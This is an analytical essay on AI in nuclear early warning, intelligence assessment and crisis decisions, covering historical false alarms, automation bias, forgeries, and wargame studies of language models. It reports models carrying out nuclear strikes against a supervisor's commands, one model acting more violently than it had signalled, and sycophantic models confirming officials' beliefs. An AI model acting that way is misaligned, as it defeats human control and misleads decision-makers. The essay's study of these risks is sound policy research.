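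In June 1980, the sensors were working, but a faulty chip corrupted messages leaving NORAD. Software that examined only the sensor data would have found nothing wrong. To catch the fault, it would have needed to read the outgoing messages or compare the screens at different command posts. A program that looked for odd patterns could probably have done so, since the missile counts made no sense. But NORAD fixed this weakness with error checks and a new format for its test messages, neither of which required AI.

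To recognise the September 1983 alarm as sunlight reflected off clouds, software would have needed earlier examples, or a model of how the sun, the clouds and the satellite could line up. The satellites were new, so there were probably few examples. Without them, a learning system might have reported an attack with as much confidence as the Soviet computer did. Comparison with a second satellite, which engineers made later, would have been more useful. Petrov was reassured because the computer reported only five missiles, but O'Hanlon thinks an AI would probably have drawn the wrong conclusion from that number, perhaps that the missiles were aimed at the Soviet leadership. He offers no evidence for this, and elsewhere in his essay he calls the outcome "anyone's guess", which seems fairer.

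The January 1995 incident is the best case for combining data. The Russian radar crews lacked only Norway's notice of the launch, and software with access to such notices could have matched the rocket to it in seconds. But somebody would have had to enter the notice, and the original mistake was a failure to pass it on. Without the notice, software that compared the rocket with known missiles might have made matters worse, because the rocket resembled a Trident early in its flight.

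The causes were therefore detectable, as the hopeful argument requires. But the crews needed one particular fact or connection, and once somebody had supplied it, a simple program or a telephone call would usually have been enough. They did not have more data than they could process. The argument is stronger for the future, because warning systems are collecting more and more data, and Agahi expects analysts may struggle to get through it in a crisis.

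### Learning to recognise an attack that has never happened

Machine learning depends on examples. A program can learn what a rising missile looks like from the many recorded missile tests and space launches, but no recordings exist of a nuclear missile attack, which might involve hundreds of missiles, decoys, jamming and the loss of some sensors.

Horowitz points out that developers would have to train the software on simulated attacks, which increases the risk of a flaw. A simulation also reflects its designers' assumptions about how a war would begin. If Russian engineers had included in the training data the single-missile opening strike that their officers feared, the software might have classified the Norwegian rocket as a clear example of one.

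Real data from peacetime only partly solve the problem. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as a key obstacle to using AI safely in nuclear decisions. In a crisis, aircraft disperse, submarines leave port and both sides may jam each other's radars. A program trained on peacetime data might flag all of this as suspicious. New weapons pose a similar problem, since a hypersonic glider does not follow the predictable arc of an older missile.

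The same shortage makes the software hard to test. To show with 95% confidence that it gives a false warning on fewer than 1 in 10,000 occasions, developers would need about 30,000 independent trials without a false warning, because (1 − 1/10,000)^30,000 is about 0.05. American officers held about 2,600 missile display conferences a year around 1980, so at that rate the trials would take nearly 12 years. Modern sensors probably produce suitable events much faster. But trials in quiet periods would show little about how the software would perform in a severe crisis, and only a handful of severe crises have occurred.

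When the software fails, engineers may not be able to find out why. Lin explains that a learning system stores what it has learned in a vast set of numbers, and people who examine those numbers generally cannot work out how the system reached a conclusion. NORAD's computers in 1979 were conventional, and its staff still could not reproduce the exact failure that occurred that year.

### Deceptive inputs

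Horowitz warns that enemies or third parties might also hack a warning system or spoof it by feeding it false signals.

A nuclear-armed enemy has much more reason to hide a real attack than to fake one, because the victim of a fake attack might retaliate. If the enemy learned how a filter uses speed, shape and altitude to screen out false tracks, it could try to make its missiles resemble the objects the filter rejects. A third party that wanted to start a war between two other states might well fake an attack.

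Schelling's trade-off between mistaking a plane for a seagull and a seagull for a plane is harder to manage when an opponent can disguise the plane. Commanders who worry about such disguises will probably loosen the filter and accept more false warnings. Using different types of sensor is still a good defence, because an infrared satellite and a radar are difficult to deceive in the same way at the same time.

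### Rarer warnings are easier to believe

Suppose the software reduces false warnings from 1 in every 1,000 occasions to 1 in 10,000. In the earlier example of a quiet period, the system would still detect 99 real attacks but give about 1,000 false warnings instead of 10,000. About 9% of warnings would then be real, up from 1%.

The table adds the severe crisis from the earlier example and a tense period between the two.

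| Chance of attack before the warning | Chance that the warning is real, with 1 false warning in 1,000 | Chance that the warning is real, with 1 false warning in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet period, 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 9% |
| Tense period, 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 91% |
| Severe crisis, 1 in 100 | 91% | 99% |

In the quiet period, ten out of eleven of the new system's warnings are still false, so an officer who believes every one will usually be wrong. In the severe crisis, the new system is clearly better. A government that would strike if it put the chance of attack at 80% would act on a warning from either system, but with the new one it would strike on a false warning a tenth as often.

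In the tense period, the same government would wait after a warning from the old system, because the chance of an attack would be only 50%, but it would strike after a warning from the new one. The software would make false warnings ten times rarer, but each one would now start a war. If fear had led the government to greatly overestimate the prior chance of an attack, most of the warnings it acted on could be false.

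The danger from false warnings is their number multiplied by the chance that a leader launches in response to one. If software makes false warnings ten times rarer, the danger falls only if the chance of launching on each one rises less than tenfold. In the earlier fault-tree example, a leader in normal times would launch after one serious false alarm in 1,000. If greater trust in the software raised that to one in 50, the danger would double even though false alarms were ten times rarer.

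Nobody knows how much trust in AI early warning software would grow. Horowitz expects it to change over time. People often trust a new and fashionable technology more than it deserves, and automation bias makes them less likely to look for errors. Later they may trust it too little, even after it has improved. On this view, the first years of use would be the most dangerous, although armed forces are also likely to test the software most carefully then.

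AI could also leave crews with less practice. Around 1980, American officers assessed a possible threat to North America about twice a week. If software filtered out nine in ten of these cases, officers would assess one about every five weeks, and the remaining cases might be the hardest to judge. Horowitz adds that commanders who fully trusted the software might employ fewer watch officers or remove them altogether, leaving nobody to do what Petrov did. Exercises could replace some of the lost practice, but officers usually know when they are in one.

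### One program behind several sensors

If a satellite and a radar each gave a false warning once in 1,000 occasions, for unrelated reasons, both would do so at the same time once in a million occasions. If one program processed the data from both, and a fault in it also made both show an attack once in 10,000 occasions, they would give false warnings together about 101 times in a million, roughly a hundred times as often.

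The shared fault makes agreement between the sensors much weaker evidence of an attack. In the quiet period, when both sensors report an attack, the chance that it is real would be about 91% if they were independent, but is only about 9% with the shared fault. An officer on duty who does not know about the fault would still believe the higher figure.

Improving the sensors would hardly help. If each of the two sensors erred only once in 10,000 occasions, both would err together by chance only once in 100 million, but the shared fault would still make them falsely agree once in 10,000. That fault might be a bad software update or a gap in the training data. Two separate programs trained on the same simulated attacks, for example, could misread the same event. Shanahan worries about a related problem, in which an error from a flawed or manipulated model spreads through connected systems because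 too few people are checking.

The Defense Innovation Unit wants to combine many sources because together they may reveal what no single source can. But if officers see only the combined picture, they lose the independent check that exposed the false displays of 1979 and 1980. One remedy is to keep at least one satellite display and one radar display that bypass the software, and to train crews to check them before accepting an alert. These checks would take up some of the time the software saves.

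### Where the saved minutes go

In Blair's timetable for an attack by land-based missiles, the duty teams have about three minutes to assess a satellite's report. If software did this almost instantly and the other steps took as long as they do now, the president's briefing would start up to three minutes earlier, leaving up to ten or eleven minutes for the decision instead of seven or eight.

That would be a valuable gain, but ground radars cannot detect the missiles until between the tenth and fifteenth minutes, however good the software is. The president would therefore start deliberating earlier, but with only satellite data. The extra minutes would reduce the danger only if the president used them to wait for the radar data.

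Military leaders often want AI to help them act faster. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that the head of Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, sees this role for AI. Space Systems Command, which buys equipment for the US Space Force, says that interceptors and tracking satellites "must be integrated with Artificial Intelligence" to counter fast, manoeuvrable missiles. Some of its planned interceptors would hit a missile while its engines were still burning, which leaves a few minutes at most to act.

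Speed makes much more sense for missile defence than for retaliation. Firing an interceptor at a false track usually wastes only the interceptor, whereas retaliating because of one would start a nuclear war. But if both rely on the same alerts, pressure to speed up missile defence may also speed up retaliation.

Better early warning could give China's leaders less time to decide whether to retaliate. A state without reliable early warning has to wait for the first explosions before it retaliates, and its leaders can then take hours or days to decide. China already seems to be moving towards launch on warning, and Gebara (2026) told a US House committee the same in April. If AI helps make China's warning reliable, its leaders will be able to decide within minutes and may feel pressure to do so. The counterargument is that a government that plans to launch on warning anyway is much safer with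 good sensors than with bad ones.

Horowitz expects governments to take fewer risks with AI when they are confident that enough of their nuclear forces would survive a first strike. That confidence probably also affects how they would use any minutes that AI saves in early warning. A government with submarines safely at sea can wait for radar to confirm or rule out an attack, while one that expects to lose most of its missiles may launch sooner.

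## AI assessments of an adversary's intentions

In November 1983, Leonard Perroots's analysts noticed a Soviet squadron that seemed to be arming for war. Better sensors would not have shown him how to respond, because he had to judge the reason for the activity. That judgment depends on which explanations an analyst considers.

Suppose Perroots had considered three explanations. The figures here are invented.

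| Explanation | Chance before the report | Chance that it would lead the squadron to arm | Chance after the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Soviets plan to attack | 1% | 90% | 7% |
| The Soviets fear that NATO's exercise hides an attack | 9% | 80% | 57% |
| Routine training | 90% | 5% | 36% |

The report makes routine training much less likely, but it does little to distinguish attack from fear, because frightened and aggressive crews both load weapons. An analyst who never considered fear would put the chance of an attack at about 17% on the same evidence, more than twice the estimate of an analyst who did.

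### The case for AI analysis

The best argument for using AI here is that it could make such omissions rarer. A large language model can read foreign newspapers, military journals and intercepted messages in many languages, and list several explanations for the same event. It can also argue the adversary's side on request. In 1984 Robert McFarlane found it hard to believe that Soviet leaders could fear an American attack. A model told to write as a Soviet general would probably have mentioned the Pershing missiles and the radio-silent flights. It could also mark sentences in a draft assessment that rest on hope or habit. It has no career to protect, unlike the KGB officers in London who sent Moscow alarming reports they did not believe.

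In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article for the London defence think tank RUSI, Leo Keay argues that AI is useful for mapping the ways a crisis could develop, and that policymakers are wrong to want it to predict who will use nuclear weapons. He imagines a group of specialised models, with one estimating how the adversary sees the situation, another assessing military strength and a third looking for ways to end the fighting. The models could examine millions of scenarios, where a human staff might examine a handful, but people would still make the decisions. Keay adds that refusing such help is also risky, because it leaves leaders relying on very few past crises.

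Simulations cannot add to the number of real crises. Keay gave his model a collection of doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, and ran it hundreds of times. He was somewhat reassured that tabletop exercises with people had pointed to similar conclusions, but this agreement is weak confirmation if the model had already been given those lessons. Running one model many times shows how its assumptions play out, and a mistaken assumption about the adversary would affect every run.

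*Algorithmic Stability*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, offers some experimental evidence for the hopeful side, though on a different question. In early 2023 its researchers gathered 29 people with at least ten years' experience in national security for a game in which they led an imaginary nuclear-armed country whose ally was in a dispute with a nuclear-armed rival. The researchers randomly divided the players into two groups. One group received an intelligence estimate of the rival's AI capabilities, and the other knew only that the rival had some. Everything else was the same, including the rival's moves, which were set in advance and grew steadily more violent.

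The two groups did not differ significantly in their overall strategy or in how they rated the risk of nuclear escalation, and both looked for diplomatic ways out. But in the last round, after heavy conventional strikes, the group that did not know the rival's AI capabilities chose a significantly harsher, though still non-nuclear, response. That group had also probed more in the first round, when 60% of its choices applied moderate pressure, compared with 36% of the other group's.

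With 29 players, the study could detect only large effects, so finding no difference in nuclear risk is weak evidence that there is none. The experiment tested what people do when a rival has AI, but none of the players received advice from an AI, so it cannot support the study's broad conclusion that AI "does not pose risks on its own".

In their discussions, some players worried that a rival's warning software might mistake extra reconnaissance flights for preparations to attack. Others expected software that had learned from history to treat war as rare and a few more flights as normal. That is a reasonable hope for a system given a neutral question and a fair sample of evidence, but the KGB's RYAN programme had neither.

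### Could modern software have corrected RYAN?

A modern system could have fixed several of RYAN's faults. It could have traced the London station's report on a cruise missile exercise to a British newspaper and labelled it as such. It could have shown that one NATO exercise explained many of the signs and that analysts should not count them as separate evidence. It might also have found that alarming reports became more common after headquarters praised them.

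But the KGB had asked its officers to look for signs of a coming attack, and the officers tried to oblige. Software that scored only what they sent would have inherited the bias. Imagine a list of 100 independent signs, each with a 10% chance of appearing before an attack and a 5% chance at any other time. Each sign that appears doubles the odds of an attack. Each one that does not appear reduces them slightly, multiplying them by 0.90/0.95. In an ordinary fortnight about five signs appear by chance:

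- An analyst who counts all 100 multiplies the odds by 2^5 × (0.90/0.95)^95, or about 0.19, so an attack now looks much less likely than before.
- An analyst who hears only about the five multiplies the odds by 2^5, so an attack looks 32 times more likely in odds terms.

The second analyst's conclusion is wrong, although the arithmetic is correct and every report is true. The KGB's compulsory fortnightly reports would have corrected this error only if officers had listed the signs they had looked for and not found. A faster or much more capable computer would have drawn the same wrong conclusion from the same reports, with more supporting detail.

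Language models might add their own bias because they are prone to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the person asking. If an official asks for evidence that the enemy is preparing to strike, a sycophantic model will find some. An official who, like McFarlane, is sure that the enemy knows he is peaceful may instead get a polished defence of that belief.

Whether AI would have corrected RYAN depends mostly on the people who set it up. An organisation whose head had already decided that the United States was preparing for war would probably have built software to confirm that fear. A more open organisation might have used AI to do some good, for example by making every assessment include the argument that the adversary was acting out of fear and a list of expected signs of war preparation that had not been seen. The Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board wanted something similar from American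 analysts, who could have done it without AI.

### How people use a machine's advice

Even a good AI assessment helps only if people give it the right weight. They may rely on it too much (automation bias) or reject it even when it is better than their own judgment (algorithm aversion).

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied both automation bias and aversion to AI in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants performed an identification task in a national security setting, with help from either a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those with a little knowledge were the most inclined to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. The results also depended on the difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI, and whether the researchers had described the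 adviser as highly competent.

The experiment's participants were members of the public who answered before today's AI systems existed, so it is weak evidence of how a trained officer would treat a current model. It does suggest that a short introductory course might be worse than none if it moves officers from mild suspicion of AI to unjustified confidence in it. Senior leaders are a separate concern because they may have less experience with the software than the staff who brief them.

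In a 1999 experiment by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored instruments in a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid that was usually right. The students knew that all the other instruments were accurate. When the aid failed to point out a problem, students who had it missed the problem 41% of the time, compared with 3% for those working without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the other instruments contradicted it. Students have less training than officers, but the finding suggests that showing contrary evidence on the same screen may not be enough to stop officers from accepting a mistaken AI assessment.

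Armed forces have shot down aircraft both by trusting a computer that was wrong and by failing to rely on one that was right. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew, after its computer classified the aircraft as an enemy missile. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. The ship's computers recorded the airliner climbing, but several crew members told the captain it was descending towards them. Relying on the computer data might have prevented the attack.

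Training people to distrust machines would therefore replace one error with the other. Officers need a way to tell when the machine is likely to be wrong, which is much harder when it assesses intentions than when it tracks aircraft. The crew of the *Vincennes* could have checked an altitude reading, but Perroots had no comparable reading to check when judging Soviet intentions.

A short AI summary might spare leaders from too much information, but it can also make terrible consequences easier to contemplate. Paul Slovic, a psychologist who has written about nuclear decisions with Herbert Lin, studies "psychic numbing", the way people's concern fails to grow with the number of lives at stake. In a 1997 experiment, he and his colleagues found that people were less willing to send aid that would save 4,500 refugees when the refugees' camp was larger. A briefing that compares options by millions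 of expected deaths is especially likely to cause this numbing, whether a person or a program writes it.

### Models that answer when they do not know

An adviser who admits ignorance is easier to use safely than one who guesses. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, takes the factual questions that a model failed to answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer.

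The rate covers only the questions a model does not answer correctly, so a model with a rate of 50% can be wrong in fewer than half of its answers. Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. If one answers 20 of the other 40 wrongly and declines the rest, 25% of its answers are wrong. If the other answers only two of the 40 wrongly and declines the rest, about 3% of its answers are wrong. An official reading a single answer might see no difference between the two models.

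It would be encouraging if a strong model rarely guessed on a test of factual knowledge, since that would show that such models need not guess often. But the test uses questions with known answers. Developers can reward a model for admitting that it does not know a date because they can check the date. They often cannot check a judgment about intentions in the same way. Even now, nobody can say for certain what every Soviet commander intended in November 1983. A model that knows the limits of its factual knowledge may therefore still be overconfident about another government's plans.

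### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The attack was conventional, and the mistake seems to have been about a building rather than a government's intentions. The case is still relevant because the mistake probably began with an old assumption that nobody checked during a very fast campaign using AI.

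The school was in the same walled compound as a Revolutionary Guard base, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). It had been part of the base until the Iranians fenced it off and converted it more than ten years earlier. Children were waiting for their parents to pick them up when the missiles hit.

The exact death toll is uncertain, but the main counts are close. Airwars (2026), a London group that investigates civilian casualties, identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or under. Iranian state media reported around 150 deaths by the next day and soon raised the figure to 168. A local prosecutor later lowered it to 156, including one fetus.

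Strong evidence indicates that the United States was responsible, but it has not officially admitted this. The Washington Post (2026) reported in March that early findings of the Pentagon's inquiry pointed to an American strike and probably an intelligence error. Donald Trump first blamed Iran, without giving evidence, and in late June said, "I don't think it was us." The Pentagon had still not published its findings in late November. Experts working for the UN Human Rights Council concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The US government rejected their report. If the experts are right, the missile did not go astray, but the planners may have thought the school was part of the base.

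AI's role in the mistake is the least certain element. American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence and can suggest and rank targets, and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) notes that press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

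*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) gives a different account, from anonymous former officers and other people familiar with the campaign. They said the compound had probably been on a target list that people had compiled over decades, and that the military used AI mainly to find unknown or moving targets. Some of these sources may have wanted to protect the software's reputation. But their account fits what an American official told the Associated Press, which was that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the attack, and that the information never reached the people who developed the targets.

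The original error was therefore almost certainly human, but AI may have contributed by helping produce targets faster than people could check them. No public evidence shows whether AI selected this target, or whether anyone skipped a check because they trusted it.

This case supports the hopeful view of AI more than the early headlines suggested. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* showed that the school had a website and had been visible online for years. Satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts hope that software will compare target lists with public maps and send any mismatch to a person. Such a check would very likely have flagged this building and would not have needed a very advanced model.

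Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for such checks and so do not get them. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that merely copies existing work can make the same mistakes faster. In a nuclear crisis, an old target list might label a base as holding only conventional missiles. If the label were wrong, software could repeat it in every assessment, and each repetition would look like confirmation.

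### Forged evidence and catalytic war

The errors described so far were honest mistakes, but fabricated reports can also mislead governments about an adversary's intentions. In 2016 a website called AWD News falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons if Pakistan interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry then said the report was fictitious.

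Johnson (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, uses the episode to revive the Cold War idea of catalytic war, in which a third party provokes two nuclear-armed states into fighting each other. Cold War planners worried that a small nuclear power might do this to the United States and the Soviet Union. Johnson argues that AI increases the number of possible culprits, because a group with no nuclear weapons could forge evidence or help to corrupt a warning system. People who are overloaded with information also tend to rely on quick, intuitive judgments, which makes them easier to deceive.

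A forger still needs a motive and a good deal of luck. Most governments would suffer badly from a nuclear war between their neighbours, so the most likely culprits are terrorists or people who do not understand what they could start. The fake story of 2016 led to one threatening message and a denial. It would have been more dangerous during a crisis, when the minister might have had other reasons to expect an attack.

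AI makes forgeries cheaper, and this changes how much genuine evidence is worth. Suppose analysts think there is a 1% chance that a rival has ordered its missiles to prepare for launch. A video then appears of a general giving the order. Assume that a real order would lead to such a video half the time:

- If forgers would produce a fake only once in 1,000 cases where there was no order, the chance that the order is real rises to about 83%.
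- If they would do so once in 20 such cases, it rises only to about 9%.

Analysts who know that forgery has become easy should hardly react to the video alone. The danger is greatest if they trust it as much as they would have ten years ago. But general suspicion also makes real messages less credible. When Khrushchev offered terms over Radio Moscow in 1962, Kennedy's advisers wondered whether hardliners had overruled him. Today they would also have to consider whether the broadcast was forged.

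AI can also help detect forgeries. Software can look for traces that image generators leave, compare shadows and buildings with satellite pictures, and search for earlier copies of the same footage. But forgers can use the same tools to test their fakes before releasing them, and a detector trained on old methods may miss fakes made with a new one. Looking for independent evidence of the event itself is usually safer. If a general has really ordered missiles out of their shelters, satellites should be able to detect some of them moving.

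This kind of checking worked after the Minab strike, but it was slow. Reuters consulted Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics, and weapons experts studied the pictures. Bellingcat, which investigates using public sources, authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile hitting the area next to the school, ProPublica reported. Bellingcat announced this on 8 March, eight days after the attack. Governments have better tools and secret sources, so they would surely be quicker. But a forgery timed for the worst hour of a nuclear crisis would only need to go undetected until a leader acted on it.

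## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

An official who asks a language model what an adversary intends may well then ask how to respond. To find out how models would answer, researchers have simulated nuclear crises in which models lead imaginary countries or advise real ones. The results vary widely. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost never recommended using nuclear weapons in one study but did so nearly every time in another.

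Two studies from 2024 started this line of research. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models run eight imaginary nations for 14 simulated days, choosing from a list of 27 actions. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that all five escalated at first and that their choices followed no predictable pattern. Nuclear attacks were rare. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and they changed their answers when details of the scenario changed. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 later models in which the models sometimes carried out nuclear strikes in violation of a supervisor's commands.

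### Payne's tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, set three models against each other: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Each pair played six games and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models led two imaginary superpowers, one with better technology and more nuclear weapons, the other with a much larger army. Their leaders' profiles plainly resemble Kennedy and Khrushchev.

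On every turn, both sides moved at the same time. Each model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next move, announced a signal, and separately chose an action, which could differ from the signal. Its 30 options ran from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

Payne also built accidents into the simulation. The nuclear actions on the list began with announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. Whenever a model chose one of these actions, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the program would replace it with an action one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

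| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached tactical nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached threats to destroy cities or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7%, by choice | 14%, by accident |
| Action matched the announced signal | 72% | 50% | 75% |
| Games won without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Games won with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

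The first three rows are out of only 14 appearances for each model, counting both sides of the game it played against itself. Claude never reached all-out war, but by the method used earlier for the 77 years without nuclear war, that result is compatible with a chance of up to about 19% per appearance.

Claude's signals were also less reliable at higher levels of violence than its average suggests. At low levels its actions matched its signals 84% of the time, but at higher levels it usually did more than it had announced. An adversary who had learned to trust the early signals would later have underestimated how far Claude would go.

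### The effect of a deadline

Nine games had no deadline other than a general 40-turn limit. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won. GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use or higher in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. If deadlines made no difference, a split this lopsided would occur by chance about three times in 1,000.

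In a contest over rare minerals, GPT-5.2 was behind on the fifteenth and last turn. It wrote that "there is no future turn to recover", chose a limited nuclear strike, and won.

However, the scenarios with deadlines also told different stories, and Payne acknowledges that he could not fully separate the two effects. One scenario with a deadline warned of an imminent nuclear attack and stated that success "requires decisive nuclear action". Another described the coming destruction of the regime and added that "all options must be considered". A model that uses nuclear weapons after reading such text is partly following instructions. But Payne reports that GPT-5.2 held back in earlier rounds of the first scenario, without an enforced deadline, so the deadline probably had some effect.

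### Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars were accidents

Three games reached all-out nuclear war, but a model chose it in only one of them. Gemini did so on turn 4 of a game in which each side feared a first strike. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times against Gemini. It had chosen a "final nuclear warning", one step below all-out war, in one game, and a campaign of several tactical strikes "strictly limited to military targets", three steps below, in the other. The accident rule raised both actions to all-out war. Payne writes in some passages of his paper that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war, but he states in his main results that it did not.

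These wars were inadvertent, although GPT-5.2 had taken a large risk of starting one. If each nuclear-level action has a 10% chance of an accident, seven of them have a 52% chance of at least one, and an accident near the top of the list can be catastrophic. Kennedy and Khrushchev faced a similar danger on 27 October 1962, when their forces were acting without their knowledge, and both looked for a way to back down.

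Payne's models could choose from 30 options, eight of which involved giving something up, from a symbolic gesture to surrender. No model chose any of those eight in roughly 650 decisions. The mildest option they chose was to return their forces to where they had been before the crisis, which they did 45 times.

Nuclear pressure seldom made a rival back off. Rivals de-escalated after 25% of the 268 actions at the nuclear level. Payne's *Shall we play a game?* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives this as the rate after tactical nuclear use, but the 25% figure also covers announcements. For tactical use and above, the paper gives 18% in one place and 14% (4 out of 28) in another. These low rates would show that nuclear threats backfire only if rivals had de-escalated more often after conventional moves.

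### What the "95%" measures

The tournament is best known for the figure of 95%, which people have used to describe several different things. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses it for nuclear threats, for games in which both sides signalled, and for tactical nuclear use. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) gives it as the share of games with nuclear signalling by at least one side, but that share was 100%. The headline of Tom's Guide's *We're doomed* says AIs launch nuclear weapons "95% of the time".

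Both sides signalled with nuclear weapons in 20 of Payne's 21 games (95%). In the same number of games, at least one side took an action at or above the level of tactical nuclear use. The exception to this second result was the game GPT-5.2 played against itself, which lasted 40 turns without getting past nuclear signalling. HotHardware's *AI Used Nukes With Terrifying Frequency In Tactical War Games Study* describes the second result as 20 matches with at least one nuclear weapon fired. That may be slightly too strong, since two of the options above tactical use are threats against cities, not attacks.

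Between 4% and 11% of the models' decisions reached the level of tactical nuclear use or higher. The lower figure comes from the paper's count of 28 such actions that left the rival a turn to respond. The upper figure assumes that both sides also took such action on the last turn of every game, for a total of 70. The 95% figure is higher because it is a share of games. An average game had about 31 decisions, and one at this level was enough for the game to be counted.

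### A benchmark with 380,000 answers

CSIS and the AI company Scale AI asked models simpler questions many more times. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), two international relations specialists wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which country had to decide, and in some versions added sentences that raised the stakes. Eight models answered every version five times, with the options in random order, producing about 380,000 answers.

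In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. The two nuclear options together made up 8% of answers from Baidu's ERNIE, the lowest share of any model, and 23% from GLM, another Chinese model, the highest. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. Recommendations to use nuclear weapons made up less than 2% of each model's answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made none.

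On average, models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues avoid calling this bias because countries have different doctrines. Pakistan, for instance, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. Added sentences warning that the state's survival was at stake and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike mattered less than the country, significantly raising the rate for only three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

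The more worrying result is how often a model gave inconsistent answers. All five answers to the same escalation question matched only 43% of the time. A model that gave its usual answer about 84% of the time would produce this rate if every question were equally difficult. For 24% of the questions, the five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options.

Consistency ranged from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Consistency does not guarantee restraint, since Gemini also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

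### English and Japanese prompts

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested whether a model's advice depends on the language of the question. Nine models advised an imaginary country on the last move of a ten-round contest. Their country had nuclear weapons and its rival had none, so a launch meant certain victory without retaliation. The prompt told the model that its leaders expected it to win, and mentioned neither civilians nor ethics. Each model answered 30 times in each language for each of three situations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched this often:

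| Its country's position | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Losing badly | 97% | 90% |
| Level with its rival | 93% | 17% |
| Already winning | 40% | 0% |

Two other Claude models also launched less in Japanese. In the level and winning positions combined, the three Claude models launched in 52 of 180 English runs and 5 of 180 Japanese runs. When its country was already winning, Gemini 3.1 Pro launched in 53% of English runs and 13% of Japanese runs, but in every French and Portuguese run. The other five models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs whatever the language.

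In a further experiment, the prompt also told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in. When the prompt was in English and its country was already winning, it launched in 93% of runs when it reasoned in English and 37% when it reasoned in Japanese. Its Japanese reasoning often mentioned moral concerns. Touchent suspects that Japanese texts about nuclear weapons focus more on the victims than English texts do, which is plausible but hard to check without the models' training data.

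An apparently harmless sentence telling the model to reason in English raised the rate in English from 40% to 93%, changing its advice about as much as switching to Japanese did.

### Why the models escalated

GPT-5.2 was tested in all three studies. It recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its escalation answers in the benchmark, reached the level of tactical use in 64% of its appearances in Payne's tournament, and launched in at least 93% of runs for every language and situation in Touchent's study. The set-ups differ too much for a strict comparison, but a fixed inclination towards nuclear weapons would be unlikely to produce all three results.

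Ankit Panda, who works on nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment, and Andrew Reddie, a wargaming specialist at Berkeley, think the models' behavior in these simulations comes largely from their training data. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and far fewer texts explain how to accept a defeat or end a nuclear war after a few explosions. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. They voice their doubts in private, so a model trained on the public record would learn the exaggerated position.

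Dustin League and William Dawson, analysts at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suspect that the rules of the games lead models to escalate. Their paper, *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), describes a simulated border crisis between two nuclear-armed states, both run by AI. The players set their own goals and could make any move they could describe. They avoided war, although there were some nuclear demonstrations, and avoided it again after the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers then told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the crisis turned into a nuclear war.

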